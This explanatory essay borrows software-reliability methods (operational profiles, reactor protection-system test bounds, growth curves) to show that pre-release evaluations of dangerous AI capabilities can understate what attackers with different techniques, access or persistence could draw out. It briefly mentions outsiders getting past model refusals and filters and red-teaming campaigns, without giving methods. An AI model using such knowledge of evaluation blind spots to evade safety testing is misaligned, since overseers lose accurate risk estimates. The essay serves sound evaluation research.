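# When evaluators' effort to elicit AI capabilities differs from that of real adversaries

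## What an operational profile is, and why effort needs one

In AI testing, elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. People rewrite prompts, connect the model to tools such as a command line, let it attempt a task many times, or fine-tune it (train it further on examples they have chosen). AI developers and government institutes do this before a model's release to learn whether it could help someone do things like break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They try techniques until new ones add little, then use that slowdown to judge how much more capability other people could draw out.

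The judgement depends on who those other people are. A hobbyist, a criminal group and an intelligence service all differ from an evaluation team in skill, money, patience and access to the model, and an attacker may start with a technique that evaluators seldom try. Since the 1980s, software engineers have worked on a similar problem: estimating how often a program that passed its tests will fail for customers who use it differently from the testers. They begin by describing how customers will use the program, and they call this description the operational profile.

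### Musa's telephone service

The concept comes from John Musa, who managed software projects at Bell Labs and helped found software reliability engineering. *The Operational Profile* (Musa, 1996) traces the idea to a 1987 book he wrote with two colleagues. They wanted tests to be as realistic as possible, so that the resulting reliability figures would reflect real use.

An operational profile is the complete set of operations that a system performs, each with its probability of occurring in use. Musa's teaching example is Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service that he adapted from a real AT&T project. A subscriber rings the service and enters the numbers where he or she expects to be at different times. The service forwards incoming calls and faxes to those numbers. If nobody answers a voice call, it tries the subscriber's pager, where there is one, and then voice mail. Musa (1999), in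 *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, gave this profile:

| Operation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 |
| Fax call | 0.15 |
| Voice call, pager, answered after paging | 0.12 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered after paging | 0.10 |
| Subscriber enters phone numbers | 0.10 |
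| Audit of a section of the number database | 0.009 |
| Add a subscriber | 0.0005 |
| Delete a subscriber | 0.0005 |
| Recover from a hardware failure | 0.000001 |

The first seven operations make up 99% of use. Fax calls have a probability of 0.15, so the testers gave them 15% of the test cases. A tester who chose operations only by their probabilities in this table would run about a million operations for each recovery from a hardware failure, and a telephone company would presumably want to know sooner whether recovery works. Musa therefore combined the profile with information about which operations are critical, so even in ordinary software, frequency of use only partly determined where testing effort went.

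### How the mix changes the result

Two things settle how often a program fails: which inputs make it fail, and how often those inputs arrive. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes this as a sum. In the simplest case the program always responds to a given input in the same way and starts afresh each time. Then

P(failure) = Σ P(x) × F(x)

where x runs over all possible inputs, P(x) is the probability that x is the next input in use, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it works. The program determines F and the users determine P. Suppose that Fone Follower had a defect that lost every fax. It would fail on 15% of operations. A defect that stopped every recovery from hardware failure would add one failure in a million. For an office that received nothing but faxes, the first defect would make the service useless and the second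 would hardly matter.

Counting defects is therefore a poor way to measure reliability. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused trouble on average once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults would lower the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that appears every five years would lower it by 0.2, ten times as much.

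The same arithmetic works for a language model once F(x) becomes a probability of failure. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on two sets of reading questions. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H asks multiple-choice comprehension questions at high-school level. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the BoolQ questions correctly and 55.2% of the RACE-H questions. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its scores serve here only to illustrate the arithmetic. For a user whose questions are 90% of the BoolQ kind and 10% of the RACE-H kind, expected accuracy is 0.9 × 90.9 + 0.1 × 55.2, or 87.3%. If the mix is reversed, expected accuracy falls to 58.8%, and the same model's failure rate more than triples, from 12.7% to 41.2%.

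The mix matters more when a model's accuracy differs more between the two sets. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same two sets, so changing the mix moves its expected accuracy only from 89.4% to 84.6%. The two models would look nearly equal if tested on the first mix, but about 26 points apart on the second. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues chose their mixes for illustration and did not measure how anyone uses these models, so the figures show only that the mix can matter this much. A wrong mix biases the estimate and weakens any confidence bound that testers attach to it.

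### Looking for faults and supporting a claim

Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, gave system testing two functions. The first is to validate that the software meets its requirements closely enough to go on to the next stage. The second is to improve the software by finding inputs on which it fails and correcting the causes. Zhao calls the first acceptance testing and the second debug testing, and argues that a tester should decide which one a test is for before writing it. In debug testing, testers deliberately favour hard or suspicious cases, whereas in acceptance testing they treat the system as if it were already in service and check whether the evidence supports a stated claim about the remaining risk.

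Zhao compares the two to driving lessons and a driving test. An instructor makes the pupil repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while an examiner follows a set protocol to reach a decision. The number of times a pupil stalls in a lesson on hill starts is a poor guide to how often they will stall on the way to work.

Evidence from fault-finding can still support a claim about future use if the testers know how far they distorted the sample. Musa and Ackerman describe testers who limit repetition to save time, which makes failures more frequent in the laboratory than in the field. On their example project, failures were twice as frequent, so they halved the measured failure rate to predict the rate in operation. Statisticians call the general method importance sampling. Testers run failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, then give those results proportionally less weight. To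 do this, they must know how likely each case is in both testing and use. They also need some observations from every region that matters because, as Zhao points out, weighting cannot make up for cases that nobody tested.

Elicitation is a form of fault-finding. An evaluator looks for the prompt, tool or training run that makes the model perform, dropping what fails and building on what works. These attempts do not resemble a random sample of what attackers do, yet people often read the results as acceptance testing. From "we tried hard and the model could not do it", they infer that "the people who get hold of this model will not be able to do it". The second claim is about future use by a particular population, so it needs either a sample of that population's methods or a correction for how they differ from the evaluator's.

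### From operational profile to effort profile

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what elicitation can involve: prompts that encourage planning, access to tools, generating several answers and choosing the best, a scaffold that guides the model through repeated steps, and several copies of a model that criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Much smaller changes can matter too. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues, who found that changing a prompt's format but not its meaning shifted the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, an older open model, by up to 76 percentage points.

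A capability score therefore depends on both the model and how it was elicited. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation behind it is only a claim about a testing configuration. For elicitation, the counterpart of the operational profile is an effort profile, which describes how a group uses its attempts on a model. It covers which techniques the group tries and how often, as well as its skill, access, compute, data, time and number of tries.

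The counterpart of a failure in software testing is a discovery, meaning a technique that raises the capability an evaluator measures. Discoveries usually come quickly at first and then slow down, and evaluators stop when they become rare. Software testers do something similar, but more formally. They fit a curve, called a reliability growth model, to the failures found so far against the testing effort spent, and use it to estimate how many failures remain and how much more testing they need to reach a target. The growth models that Musa and Ackerman describe assume that the operational profile stays the same throughout.

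The same assumption applies to elicitation. Remaining headroom is the capability that further elicitation would still reveal, so its size is undefined until we specify who is doing the eliciting. As an invented example, suppose that one technique would unlock a dangerous skill, and that each independent attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it when made by an evaluation team and a one-in-twenty chance when made by an attacker with a different background. The team has an 18% chance of finding the technique within 200 attempts, while the attacker has a 92% chance within 50. If the team's last hundred attempts turned up nothing, it may correctly predict that its next hundred will turn up little, but the same prediction may be wrong for the attacker.

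Even compute, the easiest part of an effort profile to measure, has produced a misleading plateau. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes hacking tests that the institute ran in parallel with the security company Irregular. Earlier models had levelled off quickly, so evaluators could cap a run without losing much. Models from November 2025 onwards made use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Runs at the higher limit cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most, which a lone attacker could afford. AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats any score as a lower bound if it is still rising with compute when the test ends. The institute is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by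 checking whether more compute still expands what a model can do. That would be a better stopping rule than a fixed cap, but it covers only one dimension of effort. A score that has stopped rising with compute could still rise with better tools or a better idea.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies how much evidence a failed elicitation attempt provides by comparing two hypotheses, that a model poses elevated risk and that it poses acceptable risk. Let q₁ be the chance that a given procedure draws out harmful output under the first hypothesis, and q₀ the chance under the second. If the procedure finds nothing, the odds in favour of elevated risk are multiplied by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.1, one unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds to a ninth of their previous value. With a fixed list of 520 prompts, and chances per prompt of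 0.001 and 0.0005, finding nothing multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is barely any evidence. Kaur chose these values to illustrate the calculation and did not estimate them from real campaigns.

Kaur argues that q₁ depends not only on the model but also on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. Suppose the first hypothesis is that the model is dangerous in the hands of an attacker with particular resources. If the danger appears only under techniques that the evaluators hardly use, their q₁ falls towards q₀ and the factor towards 1. They could then work for months, find nothing, and learn very little about the risk from that attacker.

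The weighted sum in Zhao's formula does not seem to transfer to misuse as it stands. Zhao concedes that attackers can choose their inputs in response to defences, so the risk they pose need not follow any operational sampling model, and recommends worst-case or game-theoretic reasoning for claims about security. One success may be enough for an attacker, and an average over attempts would hide it. But a worst case still needs limits, because an attacker with unlimited data and compute could train a new model and ignore the one under test. Every usable worst case is therefore the worst that somebody could do with some stated means. An effort profile specifies those means, even where nobody can put a probability on each technique.

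The harder problem is finding the data for a profile. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa told testers that rates of use are seldom difficult to find, because the business side of a company often has them and an earlier release can supply them. He added that a rough profile is far better than none. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities lack these sources. Attackers do not report what they do, and the few whom defenders catch may be unlike those who go unnoticed.

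### Four groups and what they bring

The table compares four groups on differences that are clear enough to describe without exact figures. Internal evaluators work for the company that built the model. External red teams are outsiders whom the company or a government asks to attack the model to find weaknesses. Open-source tinkerers modify open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download. Well-resourced attackers include state-backed hacking groups and richer criminal groups. The entries are rough judgements about typical cases, and there are plenty of exceptions.

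| | Internal evaluators | External red teams | Open-source tinkerers | Well-resourced attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights, fine-tuning and versions without safeguards, before release | Whatever the developer grants, sometimes with safeguards off | Full weights of open-weight models, ordinary accounts for the rest | Ordinary or stolen accounts and open-weight models; closed weights only by theft |
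| Skill | Strong in machine learning, thinner in each field of misuse | Strong in the field for which they were chosen | Very uneven, with a few excellent people | Strong in their own trade, uncertain in machine learning |
| Compute | Large, but in competition with training and products | Modest, often within a cap | Small per person, considerable in total | Potentially large, and free to go to one goal |
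| Private data | Training data, usage logs, unpublished tests | Their own test tasks and specialist knowledge | Little; most of it is public | Knowledge of the target, own tools, past operations |
| Time | Often days or weeks around a release | Often days or weeks | As long as the model circulates | Months or years, with the option of waiting |
| Independent people | Few, with shared habits | A handful to some dozens | Possibly thousands | Several groups that do not share methods |
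| Aim | Decide whether a model crosses a set threshold | Report weaknesses within an agreed scope | Make a model more useful, or stop it refusing | Succeed once against a chosen target |

No column is ahead of the others in every respect. Internal evaluators have an advantage in access. They can work with a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, while an outsider with an ordinary account must first get past the refusals and filters and may lose the account trying. Evaluators can also fine-tune a closed model that outsiders can only query. On tasks where this access decides the outcome, evaluators may measure more capability than most attackers will ever reach, and those attackers could have no headroom left.

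Evaluators have less time and fewer people than real adversaries, and a larger number of independent people will try more ideas. In the earlier example, a typical evaluator has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the technique. If a thousand people with the same odds each make one independent attempt, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds it, and if that person posts the method online, the others have it too. Evaluators cannot always share methods this way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. It also says that current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability.

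Evaluators and adversaries have different aims, so they direct their effort differently. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, developers who publish safety frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk, and connect test results to decisions about development or deployment. An evaluator with that task spreads attempts across a set of standard problems and wants an answer by a certain date. A hacking group that wants to get into one network can keep trying until something works, using what it already knows about the target. It has no reason to care whether the method would work anywhere else.

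Attackers also vary widely, and the last column describes only the strongest. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) tells developers to state the tools, skills and resources an attack would require, for actors ranging from novices to advanced persistent threat groups (well-organised teams that stay inside a victim's network for long periods). At the upper end of that range, groups with links to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used advanced AI agents for reconnaissance, break-ins and data theft, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*.

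Some developers accept in principle that their effort should match that of such groups. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that requires elicitation resources to be extrapolated to those available to the actors in its threat models. The reviewers credited the company with making this connection, then asked what resources it assumed those actors had.

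## A reactor protection system tested under the wrong mix of demands

Nuclear engineers can calculate how much a mismatch between testing and use may affect a reliability estimate. A reactor's protection system monitors quantities such as temperature, pressure and neutron flux, and trips the reactor (shuts it down) when one of them leaves the safe range. A demand is any event that should cause a trip. Demands are too rare for engineers to measure the system's reliability by waiting for failures in service, so testers simulate demands and use the results to estimate the probability of failure on demand, or pfd.

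The British power station Sizewell B has a computer-based primary protection system. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) report in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* that its testers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed probability of failure per demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000. A secondary system with a claimed pfd of 1 in 10,000 backed up the primary one. According to the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in its guide for inspectors, the two together had to reach a pfd of 1 in 10 million, and the case for multiplying their figures relied on the secondary system being simple hardware.

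Estimating a pfd from failure-free tests requires five assumptions, which Bishop and Povyakalo take from the safety standard IEC 61508. Demands must have the same distribution in testing as in operation, test runs must be independent, the testers must be able to detect any failure, there must be more than 100 tests, and none may fail. A protection system meets most of these easily, because it resets after each trip and the right response to a simulated emergency is nearly always to trip. Matching the distribution is harder. In *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, May, Hughes and Lunn (1995) point out that test inputs must be ones the plant could really have produced and must also occur as often as they would in operation.

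### The bound for a matching profile

If a system's pfd is q, it passes N independent tests with probability (1 − q)^N. Testers choose a small probability α, such as 0.05, and take as their upper bound the value of q at which a clean run would be that unlikely:

(1 − q)^N = α

Since (1 − q)^N is never larger than e^(−qN), a slightly cautious solution is

q = ln(1/α) / N

For 95% confidence ln(1/α) is about 3, and for 99% it is about 4.6. A bound of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 tests without a failure, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000, the number in ONR's guide. ONR's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* (2011) records that EDF and AREVA proposed 5,000 tests for their new reactor design, while the regulator expected 50,000. The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* says that by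 2017 EDF planned 50,000 for Hinkley Point C. Ten times as many tests give a bound ten times lower, provided the mix of demands is right.

### The scale factor

Bishop and Povyakalo divide demands into classes. Class i receives nᵢ of the N tests, which is a share tᵢ = nᵢ/N, and it accounts for a share pᵢ of demands in operation. If the system fails on a proportion qᵢ of the demands in class i, its overall pfd is again a sum weighted by use:

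Q = Σ pᵢqᵢ

Nobody knows the separate values of qᵢ. A clean set of tests limits them only jointly, and with the same cautious approximation the limit is

Σ nᵢqᵢ ≤ ln(1/α)

The limit works like a budget. Raising qᵢ by one unit costs nᵢ and adds pᵢ to the overall pfd, so the worst case that the tests still allow puts the whole budget into the class with the most use per test. This gives

Q ≤ S × ln(1/α) / N, where S is the largest value of pᵢ/tᵢ

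The scale factor S equals 1 when the two profiles match. It exceeds 1 whenever they differ, because both sets of shares add up to 1, so some class must have a larger share in use than in testing. Equivalently, a mismatch leaves only N/S relevant tests.

In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests across five classes of demand, and then a tenth of all demands moves from class 5 to class 3.

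| Class | Tests | Share in testing | Share in use after the shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 1 |
| 2 | 540 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 51 |
| 4 | 720 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 1 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.8 |

Before the shift, the 95% bound is 3/3,000, or about 1 in 1,000. Afterwards S is 51, so the 3,000 tests give about as much evidence as 59 well-chosen ones, and the approximate bound rises to 5.1%. This approximation is too high because the critical class has only six tests. The exact bound is 4.0%, about 40 times the bound before the shift. The software has not changed and may work perfectly in class 3, but six tests are too few to show it.

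The bound would rise less if the testers knew something about where faults lie. Bishop's 2002 paper *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* derives a scale factor by assuming that every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault. Its simplest program has an opening segment and two branches, each ten lines long. If testers send 99% of runs down one branch and users divide evenly between the two, the bound rises by a factor of 17.2. If testers divide evenly and users favour one branch, the bound does not rise, because the extra risk in one branch cancels the reduced risk in the other. Without the assumption about faults, the worst-case formula gives factors of 50 and about 2 for the same two cases. Evaluators of AI models have no comparable reason to think that dangerous capabilities are spread evenly over the techniques that might reveal them.

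### Padding the rare classes

Testers can protect against a shift in advance by adding N × Δp tests to any class whose share might be higher than expected by Δp. In the example, this means 300 extra tests in class 3, bringing its total to 306. A shift of 0.1 towards class 3 then leaves the bound unchanged. The most damaging shift is now towards class 1, and it multiplies the bound by about 2.3, to 0.23%. (The paper's table gives a slightly lower figure, apparently a misprint, since its text and formula both give 2.3.) With 300 extra tests in every class, 4,500 tests in all, the original bound holds for any shift of up to 0.1.

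The first 300 extra tests provide most of the benefit, reducing the worst rise from 40 times to 2.3 times while adding 10% to the amount of testing. Covering very rare classes can add proportionally less testing. Bishop and Povyakalo consider 50 classes so infrequent that the expected profile gives them hardly any tests. A minimum of five tests in each would add at most 250 to a programme of 4,600. But five tests in 4,600 protect against a class whose true share is about 0.1%, and would give little protection if that share turned out to be 10%.

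Cao, Dong and colleagues (2013), in *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing Process*, study the related problem of where to look for faults when the profile is known only within limits. Their tester removes each defect found and picks the next module to maximise reliability under the least favourable profile in the range. In one example with two modules and 40 tests, users spend half their time in the first module, but the tester knows only that the share is between 48% and 62%. A tester who knew the true share could expect to deliver a reliability of 0.481. The robust plan delivers 0.477, a loss of 0.8%. A tester who wrongly assumed 62% would lose 3.4%, while one who assumed 56% would lose 0.7%, slightly less than the robust plan. In this example, planning for the whole range protects against a bad guess, and that protection is worth more when the range is wide.

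### An adversary who chooses the class

In all these calculations the profile is uncertain, but nobody is trying to make the system fail. Bishop and Povyakalo's method also applies when someone is. The arithmetic below extends their example and does not appear in their paper. Suppose an opponent cannot alter the software or pick individual inputs, but can choose which class every demand comes from.

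If every demand falls in class 3, the 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%. The other 2,994 tests don't affect this bound, and three million more in the same four classes would not change it. Once the testers add enough tests in class 3, the opponent's best choice is class 1, where 234 tests give a bound of 1.3%. The next table compares four ways of allocating the tests, including an equal split.

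| Test plan | Total tests | Bound if use is as expected | Bound if 0.1 of use moves to the worst class | Bound if an opponent picks the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,000 | 0.10% | 4.0% | 39% (class 3) |
| 300 extra in class 3 | 3,300 | 0.10% | 0.23% | 1.3% (class 1) |
| 300 extra in every class | 4,500 | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.97% (class 3) |
| 600 in each class | 3,000 | 0.25% | 0.30% | 0.50% (any class) |

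Adding tests to every class restores the original bound for shifts of up to 0.1, but an opponent isn't limited to shifts that small and will again choose class 3, which still has the fewest tests. The best use of 3,000 tests against this opponent is to split them equally among the classes. This lowers the bound from 39% to 0.5%, but makes the bound for the expected use two and a half times higher. Restoring the 0.1% bound against an opponent would take about 3,000 tests in each class, or 15,000 in all. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula for a barely known profile gives the same number when any class might account for all the demands.

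If there were a sixth class that nobody had tested, the bound on its failure probability would be 1, because without tests any value from 0 to 1 is possible. Testing the other classes more heavily would not lower that bound.

Even these figures may understate the defender's risk, because they assume that demands within a class arrive at random, as they did in the tests. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, dispute whether statistics designed for random hardware failures apply to software at all. ONR's guide also describes software failures as systematic, meaning that they happen when particular values lead the program down a faulty path. The University of Bristol's account of statistical testing suggests an answer to this objection: testers sample the possible demands and estimate the proportion that fail. The randomness then comes from the demands,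 so an opponent who can choose the exact input removes it.

### Treating techniques as classes

In elicitation, each technique corresponds to a class of demand, and a failure is an attempt that draws out the dangerous capability. Suppose a team makes 3,000 unsuccessful attempts, of which six involve fine-tuning. Only those six are evidence about an attacker who relies on fine-tuning. The team would learn more about that attacker from 300 more fine-tuning attempts than from 3,000 more prompts. Evaluators should therefore deliberately test rare techniques and report the number of attempts for each, since a single total doesn't show how few attempts used a particular technique.

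Deliberate coverage helped EDF Energy find a fault in a strain alarm. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes the device, which had to raise an alarm when strain changed by more than 60 units over 7 seconds. The testers ran more than 3,000 randomised sequences, whose basic shapes came from experts and included changes that only just missed the threshold. The device failed to raise the alarm for some changes slightly beyond the threshold because an undocumented feature rounded the configured time interval down to the nearest five seconds. After reconfiguring the device, the testers ran a new set of sequences without a failure.

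Kuball attaches a numerical bound only to tests drawn at random from an operational profile. Most attempts at a rare elicitation technique are meant to find faults, so the formula's percentages do not directly apply to them. The ranking still holds, so a technique tried six times is far less well covered than one tried 1,500 times.

The numerical bound also needs a complete list of classes. Reactor engineers can get close to one because they have studied how the plant can go wrong. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a study that took its test conditions from a reactor's existing risk assessment. Nobody has a complete list of elicitation techniques, and a technique that evaluators have not thought of is like the untested sixth class.

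Elicitation attempts are also hard to treat as independent tests. A protection system starts every test in the same state, whereas an evaluator reads one answer before writing the next prompt. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so attempts on one tuned version are not tests of another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive bounds for failure-free tests that account for doubts about independence. Their method might help with repeated runs of one fixed prompt, but it seems less suited to a search in which each attempt is meant to depend on the last.

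Attackers can also try many times. The 95% upper bound after n failed attempts is the success rate at which n attempts would all fail 5% of the time. The evaluator's result is therefore consistent with an attacker having a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts of the same kind. A low failure rate per demand is reassuring for a reactor because demands are rare, but when anyone can query a model thousands of times, the attacker's success rate per attempt has to be very low.

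Finally, the bound applies only when every test is pass-or-fail and the system passes all of them. But capability comes in degrees. A model may complete half of an attack, or write an exploit that works after an expert repairs it. When a protection system fails a test, engineers correct the software and restart the count from zero. An evaluator who gets half of an attack to work keeps the method and tries to improve it. The zero-failure formula can't be used to estimate how much better the method could get.

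## Growth curves fitted to one tester's effort

When tests keep turning up faults, software testers use a reliability growth model instead of a bound for failure-free tests. A widely used one is the Goel–Okumoto curve, which Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, write as

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here m(t) is the number of faults testers can expect to find by time t, a is the number they would find if they went on forever, and b is the rate at which they find each remaining fault. If a is 100 and b is 0.01 per hour, they find about 63 faults in the first hundred hours, 23 in the second and 9 in the third. Subtracting the number found so far from a gives an estimate of how many faults remain.

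Huang and Lyu (2005), in *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency*, list the assumptions behind curves of this kind. Each unit of effort uncovers a constant proportion of the remaining faults, and programmers remove each fault at once without adding new ones. They measure effort in units like computer hours or test cases, so that a week with little testing isn't mistaken for a sign that few faults remain. But this measure still counts every hour equally, whatever the testers do with it.

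The curve also gives a stopping rule. Suppose it costs c₁ to fix a fault during testing, c₂ to fix it after release and c₃ to test for another hour. At time t, testers can expect to find ab × e^(−bt) new faults an hour, and each one saves c₂ − c₁. Testing pays for itself until the expected saving falls to c₃, which happens at

t* = (1/b) × ln(ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃)

Nagaraju and Fiondella replayed the record of a project with 397 faults, refitting the curve as the data came in. With the costs they chose for illustration, the formula first signalled release after 30,500 units of testing time. Stopping then would have cost 21% more than releasing at the best time, whereas waiting until 51,000 units would have come within 0.3% of the lowest cost. These costs exclude any faults found after the project ended. Even so, the first signal came much too early, without any change of profile in the calculation.

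Huang and Lyu also allow for the possibility that new tools or methods expose an additional fraction of faults. In that case, the ceiling a depends partly on how the testers work. In one of their data sets, nine programmers removed 136 faults from a US military command-and-control program in 21 weeks. After three and a half years the total was 188. The totals do not show how many of the extra 52 faults needed a different kind of test and how many needed only more time.

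### A search that favours one technique

A constructed example distinguishes the two. Suppose that two broad techniques, A and B, such as prompting and fine-tuning, can each lead to 20 discoveries. Anyone working on a technique makes each of its discoveries at a rate of 0.01 per hour. Evaluators have 500 hours and spend 95% of them on A.

They can expect to find 20(1 − e^(−4.75)), or 19.8, of the discoveries in A and 20(1 − e^(−0.25)), or 4.4, of those in B. The unrounded values add up to 24.3 of 40. By hour 250, halfway through, the expected total was 20.5. For a Goel–Okumoto curve, the ratio of the totals at hours 500 and 250 equals 1 + e^(−250b). This ratio is 1.184, so b is 0.0068 and the curve levels off at 25.1. The curve suggests that about one discovery is left, but the expected number is 15.7, nearly all in B.

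Over the next 100 hours, the evaluators would make 0.9 discoveries if they kept the same mix. An attacker who started from their results and spent 90% of the time on B would make 9.3. The scale factor S from the reactor case would be 0.90/0.05, or 18. The table shows the results for different divisions of the evaluators' 500 hours, with the attacker unchanged.

| Evaluators' time on B | Found, of 40 | Left according to the curve | Actually left | Attacker finds in 100 hours |
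|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 33.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 27.6 | 1.7 | 12.4 | 7.2 |
| 5% | 24.3 | 0.8 | 15.7 | 9.3 |
| 0% | 19.9 | 0.1 | 20.1 | 11.9 |

The more the evaluators neglect B, the higher the number of discoveries left to make and the lower the curve's estimate of that number. This is because they run out of discoveries in A sooner, and the curve levels off as if there were none left in B either. The team in the table that never tried B therefore has the most reassuring plateau.

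A maximum-likelihood fit to the expected times of all the discoveries levels off at 25.0, so the poor estimate doesn't come from fitting a curve to only two points.

Adding hours with the same mix corrects the estimate slowly, because only one hour in twenty goes to B. After 1,000 hours, the evaluators would have 27.9 discoveries, and a curve through hours 500 and 1,000 would level off at 28.5, implying that 0.6 remain when the true number is 12.1. After 2,000 hours, a new fit through hours 1,000 and 2,000 would give an estimate of 1.0 remaining, when the true number is 7.4. The ceiling rises with each fit, but the evaluators still appear to be within about one discovery of it. They would need 886 hours beyond the original 500 to find half of what B holds, or 44 if they worked only on B.

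They might also not notice that the original curve is wrong. It predicts 0.4 discoveries in the next 100 hours, when the true expected number is 0.9. They would find nothing in those hours about two times in three if the curve were right, and about two times in five at the true rate. Finding nothing is therefore only weak evidence for the curve.

Fitting a separate curve to each technique would solve the problem in principle, but technique B has produced only about four discoveries. If three came in the first half of the work and one in the second, its curve levels off at 4.5, but if two came in each half, it is a straight line with no ceiling.

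Wohlin faced the same difficulty in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, where he wanted to recalculate the reliability of telephone services for a new pattern of use without repeating the tests. He argued that reliability estimates tend to be too optimistic after such a change because users move into parts of the system that the testers covered less thoroughly. His method therefore needs an estimate of the faults in each part, made before testing begins. In his worked example, inspections suggest 15 faults across four services, and testers remove seven, enough to reach the required average of 50 time units between failures. Under the new pattern of use, the first three simulated failures come after 10.25, 1 and 6.5 time units.

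Wohlin suggests getting the estimates from the complexity of the code or from capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between reviewers' findings to estimate how many faults they all missed. Evaluators could compare separate teams' discoveries in the same way. But if all the teams neglect technique B, their findings will overlap heavily and the estimate will again be too low.

A more cautious calculation by Bishop does not assume that all faults are equally easy to find. A fault that causes failures at a rate λ survives T tests with probability (1 − λ)^T, so its expected contribution to the next test is λ(1 − λ)^T. This is never more than 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718, because testers have probably already removed frequent faults, and rare ones seldom cause failures. For N faults the limit is N/(eT). For the 40 discoveries, after 500 hours, the limit is 2.9 in the next 100. The evaluators'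 0.9 is well below this, but the attacker's 9.3 is more than three times as high. The attacker can exceed the limit because it holds only for the mix that the testers used. Calculating it also requires the total number of discoveries, which evaluators do not know.

### How much a wrong profile matters in software

Researchers who tested growth models against profile errors came to different conclusions. In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Mathur and Rego of Purdue University ran simulations on random flow graphs, which map the branches a program can take, and introduced errors into the operational profile. They then calculated reliability with four models: the Goel–Okumoto curve, the Musa–Okumoto curve (which flattens without ever levelling off), and a version of each that also accounts for how much of the code the tests had covered. In all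 four, the error in the reliability estimate grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile. *Investigating Coverage-Reliability Relationship and Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, by Chen, Garg and colleagues, reported the same for the two basic models.

Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, used a software system whose faults they knew in advance, so they could measure its real reliability as testing went on and compare it with the estimates from several growth models. They repeated the comparison under various operational profiles and found that profile errors did not heavily affect the models' accuracy, and that the size of the effect depended on how accurately the system had been tested.

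Musa (1994), in *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors*, examined the narrower question of how such errors affect a program's failure rate in the field. If the program isn't being changed, the effect is linear and follows directly from the weighted sum in the first section. Suppose that Fone Follower fails on 1 in 100 fax calls and on 1 in 1,000 of everything else. If faxes turn out to be 20% of use instead of 15%, an increase of a third, the overall failure rate rises by about a fifth, from 0.235% to 0.28%.

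In a growth model, the profile also determines which faults the testers have already removed. The number of faults left in any region falls exponentially with the effort spent there, so the error can be nonlinear. In the table above, the curve is right when the evaluators divide their time evenly. It understates the number of faults left by a factor of 2 when B gets 25% of their time, 7 at 10% and 19 at 5%.

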